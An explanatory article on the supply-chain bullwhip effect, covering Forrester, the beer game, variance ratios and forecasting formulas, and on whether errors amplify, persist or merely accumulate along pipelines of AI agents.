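# Error amplification in chains of AI agents and the lessons of supply chain oscillation

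## How supply chains and agent pipelines pass messages

The bullwhip effect is the growth of order variability from one firm to the next as orders travel away from the customer. Shoppers may buy a product at an almost steady rate while the shop's orders to its wholesaler vary somewhat more than its sales, and the factory at the far end of the chain alternates between overtime and idleness. Engineers and management scholars have studied the effect since the 1950s and know a good deal about its causes and how to reduce it.

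Software developers have recently started to build chains of AI agents, in which one agent gathers information, another works on what the first has written, and so on until the product is finished. Each agent is somewhat like a firm in a supply chain, because it acts mainly on a message from its neighbour and may see little of what set the chain going. This raises the questions of whether a small distortion at one end of a chain of agents grows on its way to the other, and whether the remedies that work for firms would also work for agents. The resemblance is only partial, though, and seeing where it holds requires knowing how each kind of chain works.

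### A four-stage supply chain

The textbook supply chain has four stages, each a separate firm: a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Goods move from the factory towards the customer, and orders move the other way. Each firm orders from the next one in the list, except the factory, which schedules production instead.

Each firm holds stock, the goods it has on hand. When an order exceeds the stock, the firm ships what it can and adds the rest to its backlog, the goods it still owes. The delay between placing an order and receiving the goods is the lead time. Disney and Lambrecht (2008), in *On replenishment rules, forecasting and the bullwhip effect in supply chains*, split it into a physical delay and an information delay, which is easy to forget. They report that in one British grocery chain with modern computer systems, information took 16 days to travel the length of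 the chain and goods took 19 days to come back.

Because of the lead time, a firm nearly always has orders in transit, which are goods it has ordered but not yet received. A manager who forgets them quickly orders too much. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) gives the example of a hungry diner who orders a meal whenever the waiter passes because he is still hungry. He stops only when the first plate arrives, and by then several more dinners are on their way.

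The standard way to avoid this is the order-up-to rule. The firm sets a target and each week orders whatever closes the gap:

order = target − (stock + orders in transit − backlog)

*Evolution of ARMA Demand in Supply Chains* (Zhang, 2004) defines the target as the demand the firm expects during the lead time plus a safety stock. Suppose a wholesaler sells 4 cases of beer a week, waits four weeks for deliveries and wants a safety stock of 12 cases. The target is 4 × 4 + 12 = 28 cases. The week opens with 12 cases in stock and 16 in transit. A delivery of 4 arrives, leaving 16 in stock and 12 in transit. Then the retailer, who usually orders 4 cases, orders 8. The wholesaler ships all 8 and has 8 left. With the 12 in transit, that makes 20 cases, 8 short of the target, so the wholesaler orders 8.

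If the retailer had asked for 20 cases, the wholesaler would have shipped 16, recorded a backlog of 4 and ordered 28 − (0 + 12 − 4) = 20. In both cases, the wholesaler orders exactly as many cases as the retailer did. A wholesaler who left the 12 cases in transit out of the first calculation would make the diner's mistake and order 20 cases instead of 8.

The rule works this well only while the target stays fixed. If a wholesaler takes the 8 cases as a sign of rising demand and raises the expected weekly sale from 4 to 5, the new target is 32 and the wholesaler orders 12. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (2004), in *Comments on “Information Distortion in a Supply Chain”*, list four classic causes of the bullwhip effect from their earlier work: forecast updating of this sort, batching, price changes and the rationing of scarce goods.

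### Forrester's factory and Procter & Gamble's diapers

In 1956 and 1957, people at General Electric were worried about the company's household appliance factory in Kentucky. It would run three shifts, seven days a week, then lay off half its workers two or three years later. Managers blamed the business cycle. They took the problem to Jay Forrester, an engineer who had recently moved to the management school at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *History of the Beer Game* (Martinez-Moyano, 2024) recounts how Forrester worked through the problem by hand in a notebook, with columns for employees, production, backlog and stock, and a line for each week. He used each week's figures to calculate the change in production for the next. The swings appeared even when market demand stayed constant.

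Forrester published the analysis in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1958 and at greater length in the book *Industrial Dynamics* in 1961. Writers often cite the book as the first account of the effect, but Lee and colleagues credit the article. Martinez-Moyano found a 1957 bachelor's thesis by Forrester's student Malcolm Jones that analysed oscillations in a chain of retailer, wholesaler and factory.

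Kleiner writes in *Jay Forrester's Shock to the System* that a 10% rise in retail sales of appliances became a 51% jump in orders at the factory, and that production later fell to 3% below its starting level. Kleiner presents these figures as General Electric's data, but they may come from a simulation, because the curves in the 1958 article show a model's response to a sudden 10% rise in retail sales.

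Forrester spoke of "demand amplification". The name "bullwhip effect" came from Procter & Gamble. Babies use diapers at a steady rate, and shop sales of Pampers, the company's brand, fluctuated only moderately. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*, the company's logistics executives found that distributors' orders varied surprisingly widely, and that Procter & Gamble's own orders to suppliers such as 3M varied even more. They named the effect after a whip because a small movement of the hand produces a large movement at the far end. Lee and colleagues learned the term on a visit to the company in the early 1990s. Other firms they talked to called it "whiplash" or "whipsaw", or had no word for it.

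### The beer game

Forrester's notebook exercise also became a classroom game. It went through several versions at MIT, and the product became beer only in 1973, according to Martinez-Moyano's reading of the archives. Management schools still use the game to teach, and researchers still use it to watch the bullwhip effect arise under controlled conditions.

Four players form a team, and each runs one stage: retailer, wholesaler, distributor or factory. In the version Sterman ran, pennies on a board stood for cases of beer, and players wrote their orders on slips of paper. Every player starts with 12 cases in stock and 4 more in each shipping or production delay. Each week a player takes in the beer that has arrived, ships what the neighbour has ordered, records the stock or backlog, and decides how much to order, which is the only decision in the game. A case in stock costs $0.50 a week,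 and a case of backlog costs $1.00. Every player puts a dollar into a kitty, and the team with the lowest total cost wins it.

Under Duke University's rules for the game, an order takes two rounds to reach the supplier and a shipment takes two rounds to come back. Sterman's paper gives a normal wait of three weeks in one passage but a minimum of four in another. The wait is longer when a supplier is out of stock and must first get beer from its own supplier. Only the factory has a fixed delay, because its capacity is unlimited.

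Players know their own stock and backlog, what they have ordered, and what their immediate customer is ordering from them. They are not allowed to talk to one another. Each week the retailer turns over a card showing customer demand and discards it face down, so no other player sees that demand directly. Information is not completely hidden, however, because the players sit side by side and, as Sterman acknowledges, can glance along the board at the piles of pennies.

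The customer demand hidden in the deck changes only once, rising from 4 cases a week to 8 after the fourth week. Sterman told players that the game would last fifty weeks but stopped it after about 36, so that nobody would start planning for the end.

A single increase in customer orders from 4 to 8 cases threw every team into oscillation. Factory orders peaked at an average of 32 cases, four times what customers were buying, and their variance averaged 5.5 times that of retail orders. Average team costs were ten times those of a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings and the same information. These results come from 11 of 48 games, with 44 players in total. Sterman discarded the other games because they had serious bookkeeping errors. The sample is small, but this selection probably favoured careful players, and they included executives as well as students.

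### A pipeline of AI agents

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text in reply to text. A language model agent is a language model given a role, instructions and usually some tools, such as web search, which it can use over several steps without a person approving each one. In an agent pipeline, each agent is a stage whose output becomes the next stage's input.

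Suppose a town council wants to know whether to replace its 40 diesel buses with electric ones. A researcher agent searches the web and writes two pages of findings. An analyst agent uses the findings to work out the costs over ten years. A writer agent turns the analysis into a report, and a reviewer agent checks the report before it goes to the council. A handoff is the message that one stage passes to the next. In a supply chain, the handoff is an order.

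Language models sometimes hallucinate, which means they produce statements that are false or unsupported by anything they have read. They write these statements in the same fluent prose as everything else. If the researcher agent finds no price for a charging station, it may write down a plausible one. The analyst agent multiplies that price by the number of stations, and the writer agent puts the total in the opening paragraph, where it looks like a calculated result even though the price behind it was invented. Handoffs can also lose information. For example, a summary of a page on bus batteries may leave out the warning that range drops in winter.

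### Which parts match

Relative to the path of the message, "upstream" and "downstream" point in opposite directions in supply chain research and software development. In supply chain research, the words follow the flow of goods. In *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, the 1997 paper by Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, each company orders from its "immediate upstream member", so the factory is upstream and the retailer downstream. In software development, the words follow the flow of data, so the researcher agent, which starts the pipeline, is upstream of every other agent. "Earlier" and "later" avoid this conflict, with an earlier stage sending the handoff and a later stage receiving it. The retailer and the researcher agent are then the earliest stages of their chains, and the factory and the reviewer agent are the latest.

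With the direction settled, most of the parts pair off.

| Supply chain | Agent pipeline |
|---|---|
| Customer demand | The original task |
| Firm | Agent |
| Order | Handoff |
| Lead time | Time between a request and its answer |
| Orders in transit | Requests sent but not yet answered |
| Backlog | Requests received but not yet dealt with |
| Stock | Often nothing, when agents pass text |

How well the analogy between supply chains and agent pipelines holds depends on what the agents pass to each other. Some pass quantities. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) put a language model agent in each of the four roles of the beer game and let it decide how much to order. The analogy is almost literal here, because the agents are running a supply chain with stock, backlog and delays. They also add decision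 noise, since the same agent in the same situation may order different amounts on different runs, whereas a firm that applies the order-up-to rule mechanically would always order the same amount.

The bus pipeline passes text, so the supply chain analogy fits less closely. A wholesaler who ships 8 cases has 8 fewer, whereas the researcher agent still has its findings after passing them on. It has no stock to replenish, so it has no obvious reason to ask for more than it needs. Delay also has a different effect. The wholesaler must place another order every week while earlier ones are still on the road, but the analyst agent typically does nothing until the findings arrive, so a slow researcher makes the report late without making it wrong.

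Agent pipelines may also lack the feedback loop that produces oscillation in the beer game. There, a player's order arrives as beer some weeks later and changes the stock on which that player bases the next order. In a pipeline that runs once from start to finish, nothing comes back to the researcher agent. The finished report leaves from the last stage, as if the factory delivered beer directly to the customer.

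Developers can put some of these parts back. A reviewer agent that returns a draft for revision creates a loop, and an agent that repeats a request because it hasn't yet received an answer is like Sterman's diner. Developers also choose whether later agents can see the council's original question or only the previous agent's handoff, whereas the distributor in the beer game cannot see the retailer's cards.

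Errors in text are also harder to measure than swings in orders. An order for 8 cases is twice an order for 4, so a plot of a year's orders shows whether the swings widen from stage to stage. It is much less clear how much the error has grown when two pages of findings contain one invented price and the finished report repeats the price, draws a wrong conclusion from it and leaves out the warning about winter.

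## What counts as amplification

The total error in a chain can grow even when no single error in it does. Ten agents that each make a few slips will make many in total, whereas in the beer game a single step change in demand grew as players passed it on. Telling these two kinds of growth apart requires measuring what happens at a single stage. Orders are the easiest place to start because they are numbers.

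### The variance ratio

Variance measures how widely a series of numbers swings. To calculate it, take each number's distance from the average, square it, and average the squares. Suppose a retailer orders 3, 4, 5 and 4 cases of beer over four weeks. The average is 4, the squared distances are 1, 0, 1 and 0, and the variance is 0.5. The wholesaler who receives these orders sends the distributor orders for 2, 4, 6 and 4 cases, which have a variance of 2. The variance ratio compares the two:

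variance ratio = variance of orders sent ÷ variance of orders received

The variance ratio here is 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4. It is 4 even though the swings have only doubled, from one case either side of the average to two, because variance is calculated from squared deviations. Some researchers prefer the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, and would report a ratio of 2 for the same orders.

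A variance ratio above 1 at one firm shows only that this firm amplifies. For the bullwhip effect as Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997) define it, the distortion must also move up the chain in amplified form. The ratio for the whole chain is the product of the individual firms' ratios. If the wholesaler's ratio is 4 and the distributor's is 1.5, the distributor's orders have 6 times the variance of the retailer's. The beer game's ratio of 5.5 between factory and retail orders built up over three stages, equivalent to roughly 1.8 per stage.

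The ratio does not separate overreaction to incoming orders from unrelated errors that an agent adds. Suppose a wholesaler passes on the retailer's orders faithfully but sometimes miscounts the stock. If the retailer's orders have a variance of 0.5 and the miscounts add another 0.5, the ratio is 2, although the wholesaler has not amplified the variation in the retailer's orders. This confusion is likely with language model agents, because decision noise makes their orders vary even when the orders they receive do not.

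### The gain of a single error

Gain avoids the problem by following one distortion through a stage. An experimenter runs the stage twice, changing only one thing in the handoff it receives, and compares the results:

gain = size of the difference leaving the stage ÷ size of the difference entering it

In the earlier example, the retailer's order rose from 4 cases to 8. The wholesaler with a fixed target also raised its order from 4 to 8, a gain of 1. The wholesaler who raised the target ordered 12, 8 more than usual, so the gain was 2.

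Suppose the retailer goes back to ordering 4 cases the following week and the wholesaler lowers the target again. The wholesaler then orders nothing, because the extra cases from the week before already cover the need. Over the two weeks, the retailer and the wholesaler each ordered 12 cases, but the distributor received an order for 12 one week and none the next. Gain in a supply chain therefore has to refer to the weekly change, since the swing doesn't show up in the total.

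Gain and the variance ratio are closely related. If a stage multiplies every deviation by the same gain and also adds some unrelated variation of its own, then

variance ratio = gain² + (variance the stage adds ÷ variance of orders received)

The overreacting wholesaler, with orders of 2, 4, 6 and 4, has a gain of 2 and adds no variance, so the ratio of outgoing to incoming variance is 4. The wholesaler who miscounts has a gain of 1 and adds as much variance as came in, so the ratio is 2. With agents, an experimenter can separate gain from added variance only by running the same input many times, with and without the change, and comparing the averages.

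For text, the gain also depends on how one measures error. Suppose the researcher agent in the bus pipeline puts the price of a charging station 20% too high, and charging stations make up a quarter of the total cost. The analyst agent's total is then 5% too high, so the gain is 0.25. If one counts false statements instead, the gain is 3, because one wrong price has led to a wrong cost for the stations, a wrong total and a wrong cost per bus. And if the costs of electric and diesel buses are within 5% of each other, the error may reverse the recommendation. A recommendation is either right or wrong, so its error has no size from which to calculate a gain. A council worried about its budget and an editor checking every sentence could reasonably disagree about whether this pipeline amplifies errors.

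### Growth without amplification

Amplification means a gain above 1. At a gain of 1, an error persists and reaches the end of the chain at its original size. At a gain below 1, it shrinks, which is attenuation. Accumulation refers to how many errors the stages add, and it can happen at any gain.

If each of ten agents in a chain does its job correctly 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten get it right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If one mistake anywhere spoils the product, the failure rate rises from 5% after one stage to about 40% after ten. No agent has made another agent's mistake worse, so this eightfold rise is not amplification, although it looks like it on a chart. The average number of mistakes per run is just 10 × 0.05 = 0.5.

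Now take ten agents that never make a mistake of their own but enlarge whatever error they receive by half. After n stages with the same gain,

final error = original error × gainⁿ

and 1.5¹⁰ is about 58. One small error at the start arrives 58 times as large.

Real chains can do both at once. The table shows what happens to one error of size 1 that enters a chain of ten stages, and the total if each stage instead adds a new error of size 1.

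| Gain at each stage | | One error after ten stages | Total from ten fresh errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Attenuation | 0.001 | 2 |
| 1 | Persistence | 1 | 10 |
| 1.1 | Amplification | 2.6 | 16 |
| 1.5 | Amplification | 58 | 113 |

The totals assume the worst case, in which all the errors point the same way. At a gain of 0.5, the total never exceeds 2, however long the chain, because old errors fade as fast as new ones arrive. After ten stages at a gain of 1.1, the total is 16, not far from the 10 that accumulation alone would produce. Someone who sees only the finished product would struggle to tell such mild amplification from none.

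Measuring variance at every stage makes it easier to tell amplification from accumulation. Suppose each stage passes on what it receives unchanged and adds as much new variance as the original signal had. The variance then grows from 1 to 2 to 3 and so on, and the ratio of output to input variance falls from 2 at the first stage to 1.5 at the second and 1.1 at the tenth. In a chain where each stage has a gain of 1.5, the ratio never drops below 1.5², or 2.25. A ratio that falls towards 1 along the chain is therefore a sign of accumulation, at least if the stages are alike.

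The two problems need different repairs. Halving each agent's error rate from 5% to 2.5% raises the success rate of the ten-agent chain from 60% to 78%. In the amplifying chain, halving the original error reduces the final error from about 58 times the original to about 29 times. Reducing the gain from 1.5 to 1.2 instead would bring it down to about 6 times, since 1.2¹⁰ is about 6.

This kind of growth also has limits. Orders cannot fall below zero, factories run out of capacity, and a report can at most be entirely wrong. The formula describes how a small deviation grows before it reaches such a limit.

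### The argument from supply chains to agents

The case for expecting something like the bullwhip effect in chains of agents rests on four premises:

1. Each stage sees only the message from the stage before it.
2. Its response is larger than the change it received.
3. The responses of different stages do not cancel.
4. Nothing along the way restores the original.

If all four premises are true, every stage multiplies a deviation, so it grows geometrically, as in the formula above. But linking agents in a chain guarantees at most the premise about what each stage sees. The other three depend on what the agents do, and any of the four can be false.

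A stage may well see more than the last message. One line of code can attach the council's original question to every handoff, and an analyst agent that sees the question can notice that the researcher has answered a different one.

The argument depends mostly on the premise about oversized responses, which economic theory does not guarantee even for firms. *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect* (Bray and Mendelson, 2012) models a firm that pays both for having the wrong amount of stock and for having the wrong production capacity. If stock mistakes cost more, the cheapest policy can be to let orders swing more widely than demand, but if capacity mistakes cost more, the firm does better to keep production steady and let stock absorb the swings. For example, a product with a longer shelf life is cheaper to store, so the firm keeps more of it and reacts less sharply when demand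 jumps. Bray and Mendelson conclude that only data can settle whether firms amplify.

An analyst agent in a text pipeline has no stock or capacity to balance, so this reasoning gives no basis for predicting whether it will amplify or dampen errors. Its gain depends on the task. An agent that multiplies an incorrect price by the number of stations leaves the percentage error unchanged, while an agent that condenses ten pages into one may drop the incorrect price, perhaps along with some true statements.

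Errors often cancel where paths meet. If one of a factory's twenty wholesalers orders 5 cases too many and another orders 5 too few, the factory's total orders don't change. Three researcher agents that estimate the same price independently may also err in different directions, and the average will then be better than most of their estimates. Averaging would help much less if all three ran on the same language model and shared its errors.

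A stage partway along the chain can also check the original source. A wholesaler who counts the stock corrects errors in the records, and an agent that opens the cited web page finds the true price there. One such stage can outweigh several that amplify errors, because gains multiply. Two stages that each double an error and one that cuts it to a fifth have a combined gain of 2 × 2 × 0.2 = 0.8. The order of the stages matters only for errors that enter late, since an agent cannot correct a mistake that a later agent makes.

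### Amplification in real industries

*In Search of the Bullwhip Effect* (Cachon, Randall and Schmidt, 2007) uses US industry-level data to look for the bullwhip effect, in which firms respond more strongly than their customers' orders warrant. It counts an industry as amplifying if the variance of the material flowing in exceeds the variance of its sales. Wholesale industries amplified, but retail industries generally did not, and neither did most manufacturing industries.

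Bray and Mendelson count 39 of the 75 industries in that study as amplifying, which leaves 36 that did not. *On empirically estimating bullwhip effects*, by Yao, Duan and Huo, surveys earlier field studies and reports that these industries' variance ratios ranged from 0.15 to 4.15. The industry with the lowest ratio took in goods far more steadily than it sold them.

Much of this smoothing is a response to seasonal demand. A toy manufacturer that expects high sales in December can produce at an even pace from the summer onwards and build up stock, so its production varies much less than its sales. When Cachon and colleagues removed seasonal patterns from the data, 61 of the 75 industries amplified. They also found that industries with less seasonal demand were more likely to amplify.

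Both counts are correct. For a supplier, the relevant one is 39, because the supplier has to cope with all the variation in its customers' orders, predictable or not. The count of 61 is more informative about how firms respond to changes they could not predict from the calendar, which is closer to what happens in the beer game.

Bray and Mendelson repeated the test on individual firms, using the quarterly accounts of US public companies from 1974 to 2008. They report a sample of 4,689 companies in the abstract but a final sample of 4,297 in the data section. Company accounts do not list orders, so Bray and Mendelson inferred them from the cost of goods sold and the change in stock. If a firm sells goods that cost it $100 million in a quarter and its stock grows by $10 million, it must have taken in $110 million of goods.

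About 65% of the firms amplified demand variance. On average, orders had 15.8% more variance than demand, but the median excess was only 6.7%. Firms differed so much that only 24% had an excess between half and twice the mean. The average excess was nearly 20% for manufacturers and nearly 18% for wholesalers, but slightly below zero for retailers, mainly because they smoothed seasonal variation. The average was positive in 26 of 31 industries, and in 30 after Bray and Mendelson removed seasonality.

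Most firms amplify, but only about half of the industries do. Bray and Mendelson trace much of the difference to aggregation. If one toy maker raises its monthly orders by 5 truckloads while another cuts its orders by 5, the industry total stays flat, though both firms' suppliers must cope with the change. Seasonal changes do not cancel, because every toy maker prepares for the same December. Adding firms together therefore hides the amplification and leaves the smoothing visible. When Bray and Mendelson grouped their firms into broader and broader industries, the mean excess fell from 15.8% to 5.5%, then to 1.2%, and finally below zero.

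Adding up data over longer periods also lowers the variance ratio. Yao and colleagues cite a European retail store where ratios ran from 1.31 to 3.04 in weekly data but only from 1.08 to 2.03 in four-week totals. In their own daily data on 487 products from a Chinese supermarket chain, ratios fell when they combined stores, days or products. Some of this reduction is real when a distribution centre receives the combined orders of many stores, because the total is steadier. A manager at the chain told them that the company had never worried about amplification, because it did not seem as bad there as people would expect.

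Measured amplification also depends on what is compared. Bray and Mendelson compare what goes into a firm with what comes out of it. *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect Using Two-Echelon Data* instead links US suppliers to their major customers and measures how variability changes from one to the other. The average ratio across 14,933 observations of these pairs between 1976 and 2009 was 1.90, well above the 1.158 that Bray and Mendelson found inside firms.

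These figures support the premise of oversized responses for most firms, but they offer much less support for geometric growth along a whole chain. Three firms in a row with the mean ratio of 1.158 would multiply the variance by about 1.55, compared with 5.5 in the beer game. The true figure is probably higher, because quarterly accounts don't show weekly swings. Still, if variability grew strongly at every step from shop to factory, manufacturers should face much more volatile demand than retailers. Cachon and colleagues found no substantial difference between them, though their industry totals could mask one. Bray and Mendelson acknowledge that studying firms one at a time limits what they can say about entire supply chains.

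In their data, firms evidently also amplify changes in demand that they know about early. They sorted the non-seasonal part of the amplification by how early firms could see the change in demand. Changes visible less than a quarter ahead accounted for 51% of it, and changes visible more than nine months ahead accounted for 30%.

### Seventeen-fold amplification among independent agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) appears to measure amplification in AI agents directly. It reports that teams of independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and that central coordination limits the factor to 4.4. If these factors were gains, two stages with a gain of 17.2 would make an error almost 300 times as large.

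Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and software engineering. In an independent team, several agents work on the same task without exchanging messages, and a final step combines their answers. A centralized team has an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work and checks the results. In a decentralized team the agents debate with one another, and a hybrid team has both an orchestrator and some direct exchange between agents. Teams and single agents had the same total budget, so each team member had a smaller budget than an agent working alone.

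The paper contains two measures of error amplification. The first is the team's error rate divided by the single agent's error rate on the same tasks. Kim and colleagues call the second trace-level amplification and estimate it by analysing the tokens, or fragments of words, in the logs of the agents' work. The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 come from this second measure, which is 1.0 for a single agent, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 7.8 for decentralized ones.

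The two measures give very different results. The single agent succeeded on 46.6% of tasks and the independent teams on 37.0%, so their failure rates were 53.4% and 63.0%. The independent teams therefore failed about 1.2 times as often. Their failure rate could not have been 17.2 times the single agent's, because that would exceed 100%. Centralized teams have a trace-level factor of 4.4, but their failure rate was practically the same as the single agent's.

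The pattern is similar for factual errors. Independent teams made 4.6% more of them than the single agent, while the three kinds of team whose members communicate made 22.7% fewer on average. Kim and colleagues also counted specific kinds of error, including contradictions, calculations that drift from the right answer, and forgotten context. The independent teams stayed within the single agent's range on all three. The seventeenfold increase in the logs is therefore not an increase in the number of wrong answers that reach the user.

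The factor of 17.2 compares one whole system with another, so it would not be a gain along a chain even if it described wrong answers. Gain compares the size of an error when it leaves a stage with its size when it entered. Independent agents receive nothing from one another, so none of them can enlarge another's error. Each starts from the original task, so the premise that an agent sees only the previous message is false for all of them. Multiplying the factor by itself for a longer chain would therefore be meaningless.

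Independent teams, whose agents exchange no messages, can produce more errors than one agent without amplifying any. Suppose three agents each have a 5% chance of stating something false, and the final step pastes their answers together. The chance that the result contains a falsehood is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. That is nearly three times the single agent's rate, and the increase comes entirely from accumulation. Kim and colleagues describe individual mistakes as cascading to the final output, but in an independent team a mistake can only pass directly from the agent that made it to the combined answer.

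The trace-level factor also predicts a team's performance poorly. Kim and colleagues assign each kind of team one value and use it for every task, but independent teams, with a factor of 17.2, did about 57% better than the single agent at financial analysis and 70% worse at planning tasks in the video game Minecraft. In an analysis of 180 combinations of model, team and task, a higher factor seemed to hurt performance more when the agents had many tools. When Kim and colleagues extended the analysis to 260 combinations, that effect changed sign and was no longer statistically significant. The factor on its own had no significant effect either. Its combined effect with the single agent's success rate was significant, but not after they corrected for testing many effects at once.

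The centralized teams come closest to a chain, because their workers pass findings to an orchestrator that acts on them. Someone could measure the gain there by planting a wrong figure in one worker's findings and checking how much of the error remains in the orchestrator's answer. The lower rate of factual errors in teams that communicate suggests that the gain might be below 1, meaning that the orchestrator attenuates errors. This is only a hint, because those teams also divide the work differently from a single agent, which alone could change how many errors they make in the first place.

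## Forecasts and delays

A firm has to estimate future sales from past ones and order goods in advance. Together, these are enough to make its orders swing more widely than its sales, even if it makes no mistakes. People often widen the swings further by losing track of what they have already ordered.

### One week of unusual sales

Suppose a shop sells 20 cases of beer a week and follows the order-up-to rule. It forecasts sales by averaging the last five weeks. Ignoring safety stock, its target is 40 cases, enough to cover two weeks of sales. Then customers buy 25 cases in one week.

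The five-week average rises from 20 to 21. The target covers two weeks, so it rises twice as much, from 40 to 42. The shop orders 27 cases, 25 to replace what it sold and 2 to reach the new target. Sales rose by 5 cases and orders rose by 7, a gain of 1.4.

Sales then return to 20. The unusual week stays in the average for four more weeks, so the target stays at 42 and the shop orders 20 a week. In the fifth week, the unusual week drops out of the average, the target falls back to 40, and the shop orders only 18. Over the six weeks the shop has ordered as much as it sold, but the wholesaler has seen a larger jump than the shop did, followed by a dip that did not occur in the shop's sales.

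The shop has behaved sensibly throughout. When sales reach 25, it cannot tell whether the rise is due to chance or will last, so it raises its forecast part of the way to 25. A fixed target would have avoided the swing, but if the rise had lasted, the shop would have had too little beer on the way.

The delay matters because the forecast is for one week and the target is for all the weeks the shop has to cover. If the target covered four weeks, the same change in the forecast would have added 4 cases to the order instead of 2.

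### The formula for one stage

The general formula comes from *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain* (2000) by Chen, Drezner and colleagues, who also derive it in a book chapter, *The Bullwhip Effect*. In the formula, p is the number of weeks in the average and L is the number of weeks the target covers. Simchi-Levi, one of the four researchers, defines L as the lead time plus one in the lecture *Analysis of Inventory Models with Limited Demand Information*. L includes the extra week because a shop that orders once a week also needs enough beer to last until its next order takes effect. The shop in the example has L = 2, so its lead time is one week.

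Each week, the latest sales enter the average and the oldest leave it:

change in forecast = (latest sales − sales p weeks earlier) ÷ p

The target changes by L times this amount. The order replaces the latest sales and adds the change in the target:

order = latest sales + (L/p) × (latest sales − sales p weeks earlier)

Collecting the terms gives

order = (1 + L/p) × latest sales − (L/p) × sales p weeks earlier

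Two facts about variance complete the derivation. Multiplying a random number by a constant multiplies its variance by the square of that constant, and the variances of independent numbers add up, even when one number is subtracted from the other. If sales in different weeks are independent and equally variable, then

variance ratio = (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

For the shop, L/p is 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4, and the ratio is 1 + 0.8 + 0.32 = 2.12. The example gives the same answer, since a deviation of 5 cases in sales produced deviations of 7 and −2 in orders, and (49 + 4) ÷ 25 = 2.12.

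If the wholesaler and the distributor forecast in the same way from the orders they receive, each of them multiplies the variance again. After three stages, the variance of orders is at least 2.12³, or about 9.5, times the variance of sales. The actual figure in this model is higher, about 13.5, because the shop's orders are no longer independent from week to week. A high order leads to a low one five weeks later, so the wholesaler's average drops a high week just as it adds a low one, and the target moves further than it would if orders were independent.

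Chen and colleagues present the single-stage formula as a lower bound as well. It is exact if the safety stock is fixed, but many firms recalculate their safety stock from how much recent sales have varied, which moves the target for a second reason. For sales that follow a bell curve, Simchi-Levi's lecture adds a term of at least z²L/p², where z is the number of standard deviations of demand that the safety stock is meant to cover. With z = 2, the shop's ratio rises from 2.12 to at least 2.44.

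Assuming independent sales makes the bound too high if a good week tends to follow a good week. The sales entering the average then resemble those leaving it, so the forecast moves less. With a correlation of 0.9 between consecutive weeks, the bound for the shop falls from 2.12 to about 1.46. The model also lets the shop return beer for free when its target drops by more than it has sold, which real suppliers rarely allow. Chen and colleagues found in simulations that this made little difference.

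The ratio also does not shrink when a manufacturer serves many shops. Chance variations in different shops' sales partly cancel, so the total orders it receives are steadier than any one shop's orders, but the shops' total sales are steadier too. The bound on the ratio between the two totals is the same as for a single shop.

### Longer averages and shorter lead times

L and p enter the formula only as the ratio L/p. A firm that doubles the number of weeks its target covers therefore needs twice as much sales history to keep amplification unchanged. The table gives the variance ratio for one stage, with the lower bound for three stages in brackets.

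| Weeks the target covers (L) | 5-week average | 10-week average | 20-week average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.48 (3.2) | 1.22 (1.8) | 1.11 (1.3) |
| 2 | 2.12 (9.5) | 1.48 (3.2) | 1.22 (1.8) |
| 4 | 3.88 (58) | 2.12 (9.5) | 1.48 (3.2) |

Longer averages respond more slowly to real changes in demand. If customers start buying 25 cases a week instead of 20, a five-week average reaches 25 after five weeks, but a 20-week average has only reached 21.25 by then, so the firm will be short of beer for longer. Shorter lead times don't have this drawback, although they may be expensive to achieve.

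The forecasting method also affects amplification. Many firms use exponential smoothing, in which the new forecast is a weighted average of the latest sales and the previous forecast. Chen and colleagues compared it with a moving average at settings that made the two forecasts equally accurate. Exponential smoothing amplified more because it gives the latest week more weight. For the shop, that week would count for a third of the forecast instead of a fifth, and the variance ratio would be 2.87 instead of 2.12. Forecasting a trend raises the ratio further, even when sales have no trend, because the firm must estimate one more quantity from the same noisy figures.

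Firms may also have to forecast the lead time. Michna and Nielsen (2013), in *The impact of lead time forecasting on the bullwhip effect*, found that estimating the lead time from recent deliveries adds two more amplifying terms. After one slow delivery, the firm expects more slow deliveries and raises its target to cover the longer wait.

A firm can order only part of what it needs to return to its target. *On the bullwhip and inventory variance produced by an ordering policy* shows mathematically that this also reduces amplification.

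Real firms seem to do at least some of this. A firm with L = 2 would need to average demand over about 27 weeks to produce the mean variance ratio of 1.158 that Bray and Mendelson found in company accounts. The typical firm probably reacts more sharply than those quarterly figures suggest.

### Forgetting what is on the way

Forecasting alone cannot explain the swings in orders in the beer game. In a 1989 journal article, Sterman used a computer search to find the lowest-cost settings for a simple ordering rule. With those settings, the forecast of incoming orders stayed at 4 cases a week even after customers had begun to buy 8, and falling stock triggered larger orders.

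The rule is a looser version of the order-up-to rule:

order = expected orders + a × (target − stock − b × orders in transit)

Stock here means inventory minus backlog, and an order can't be negative. The share of the shortfall that the player tries to correct each week is a, and the share of orders in transit that the player takes into account is b. A player with b = 1 counts all of them, while one with b = 0 ignores each order until the beer arrives.

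Sterman fitted the rule to each of the 44 players, and on average it explained 71% of the variation in a player's orders. Costs were lowest with a = 1 and b = 1. The players averaged 0.26 for a and 0.34 for b, which means they took into account only about a third of the beer they had ordered but not yet received. Only five players counted more than two-thirds of it.

Suppose a factory is 30 cases short, corrects two-thirds of any shortfall each week and waits three weeks for new beer. A manager who counts orders in transit orders 20 extra cases in the first week, about 7 in the second and 2 in the third, or about 29 in all. A manager who ignores them still sees a shortfall of 30 each week and orders 20 extra cases each time, 60 in all. Once all the beer arrives, the factory has 30 cases too many, and the manager cuts orders as sharply as he or she raised them.

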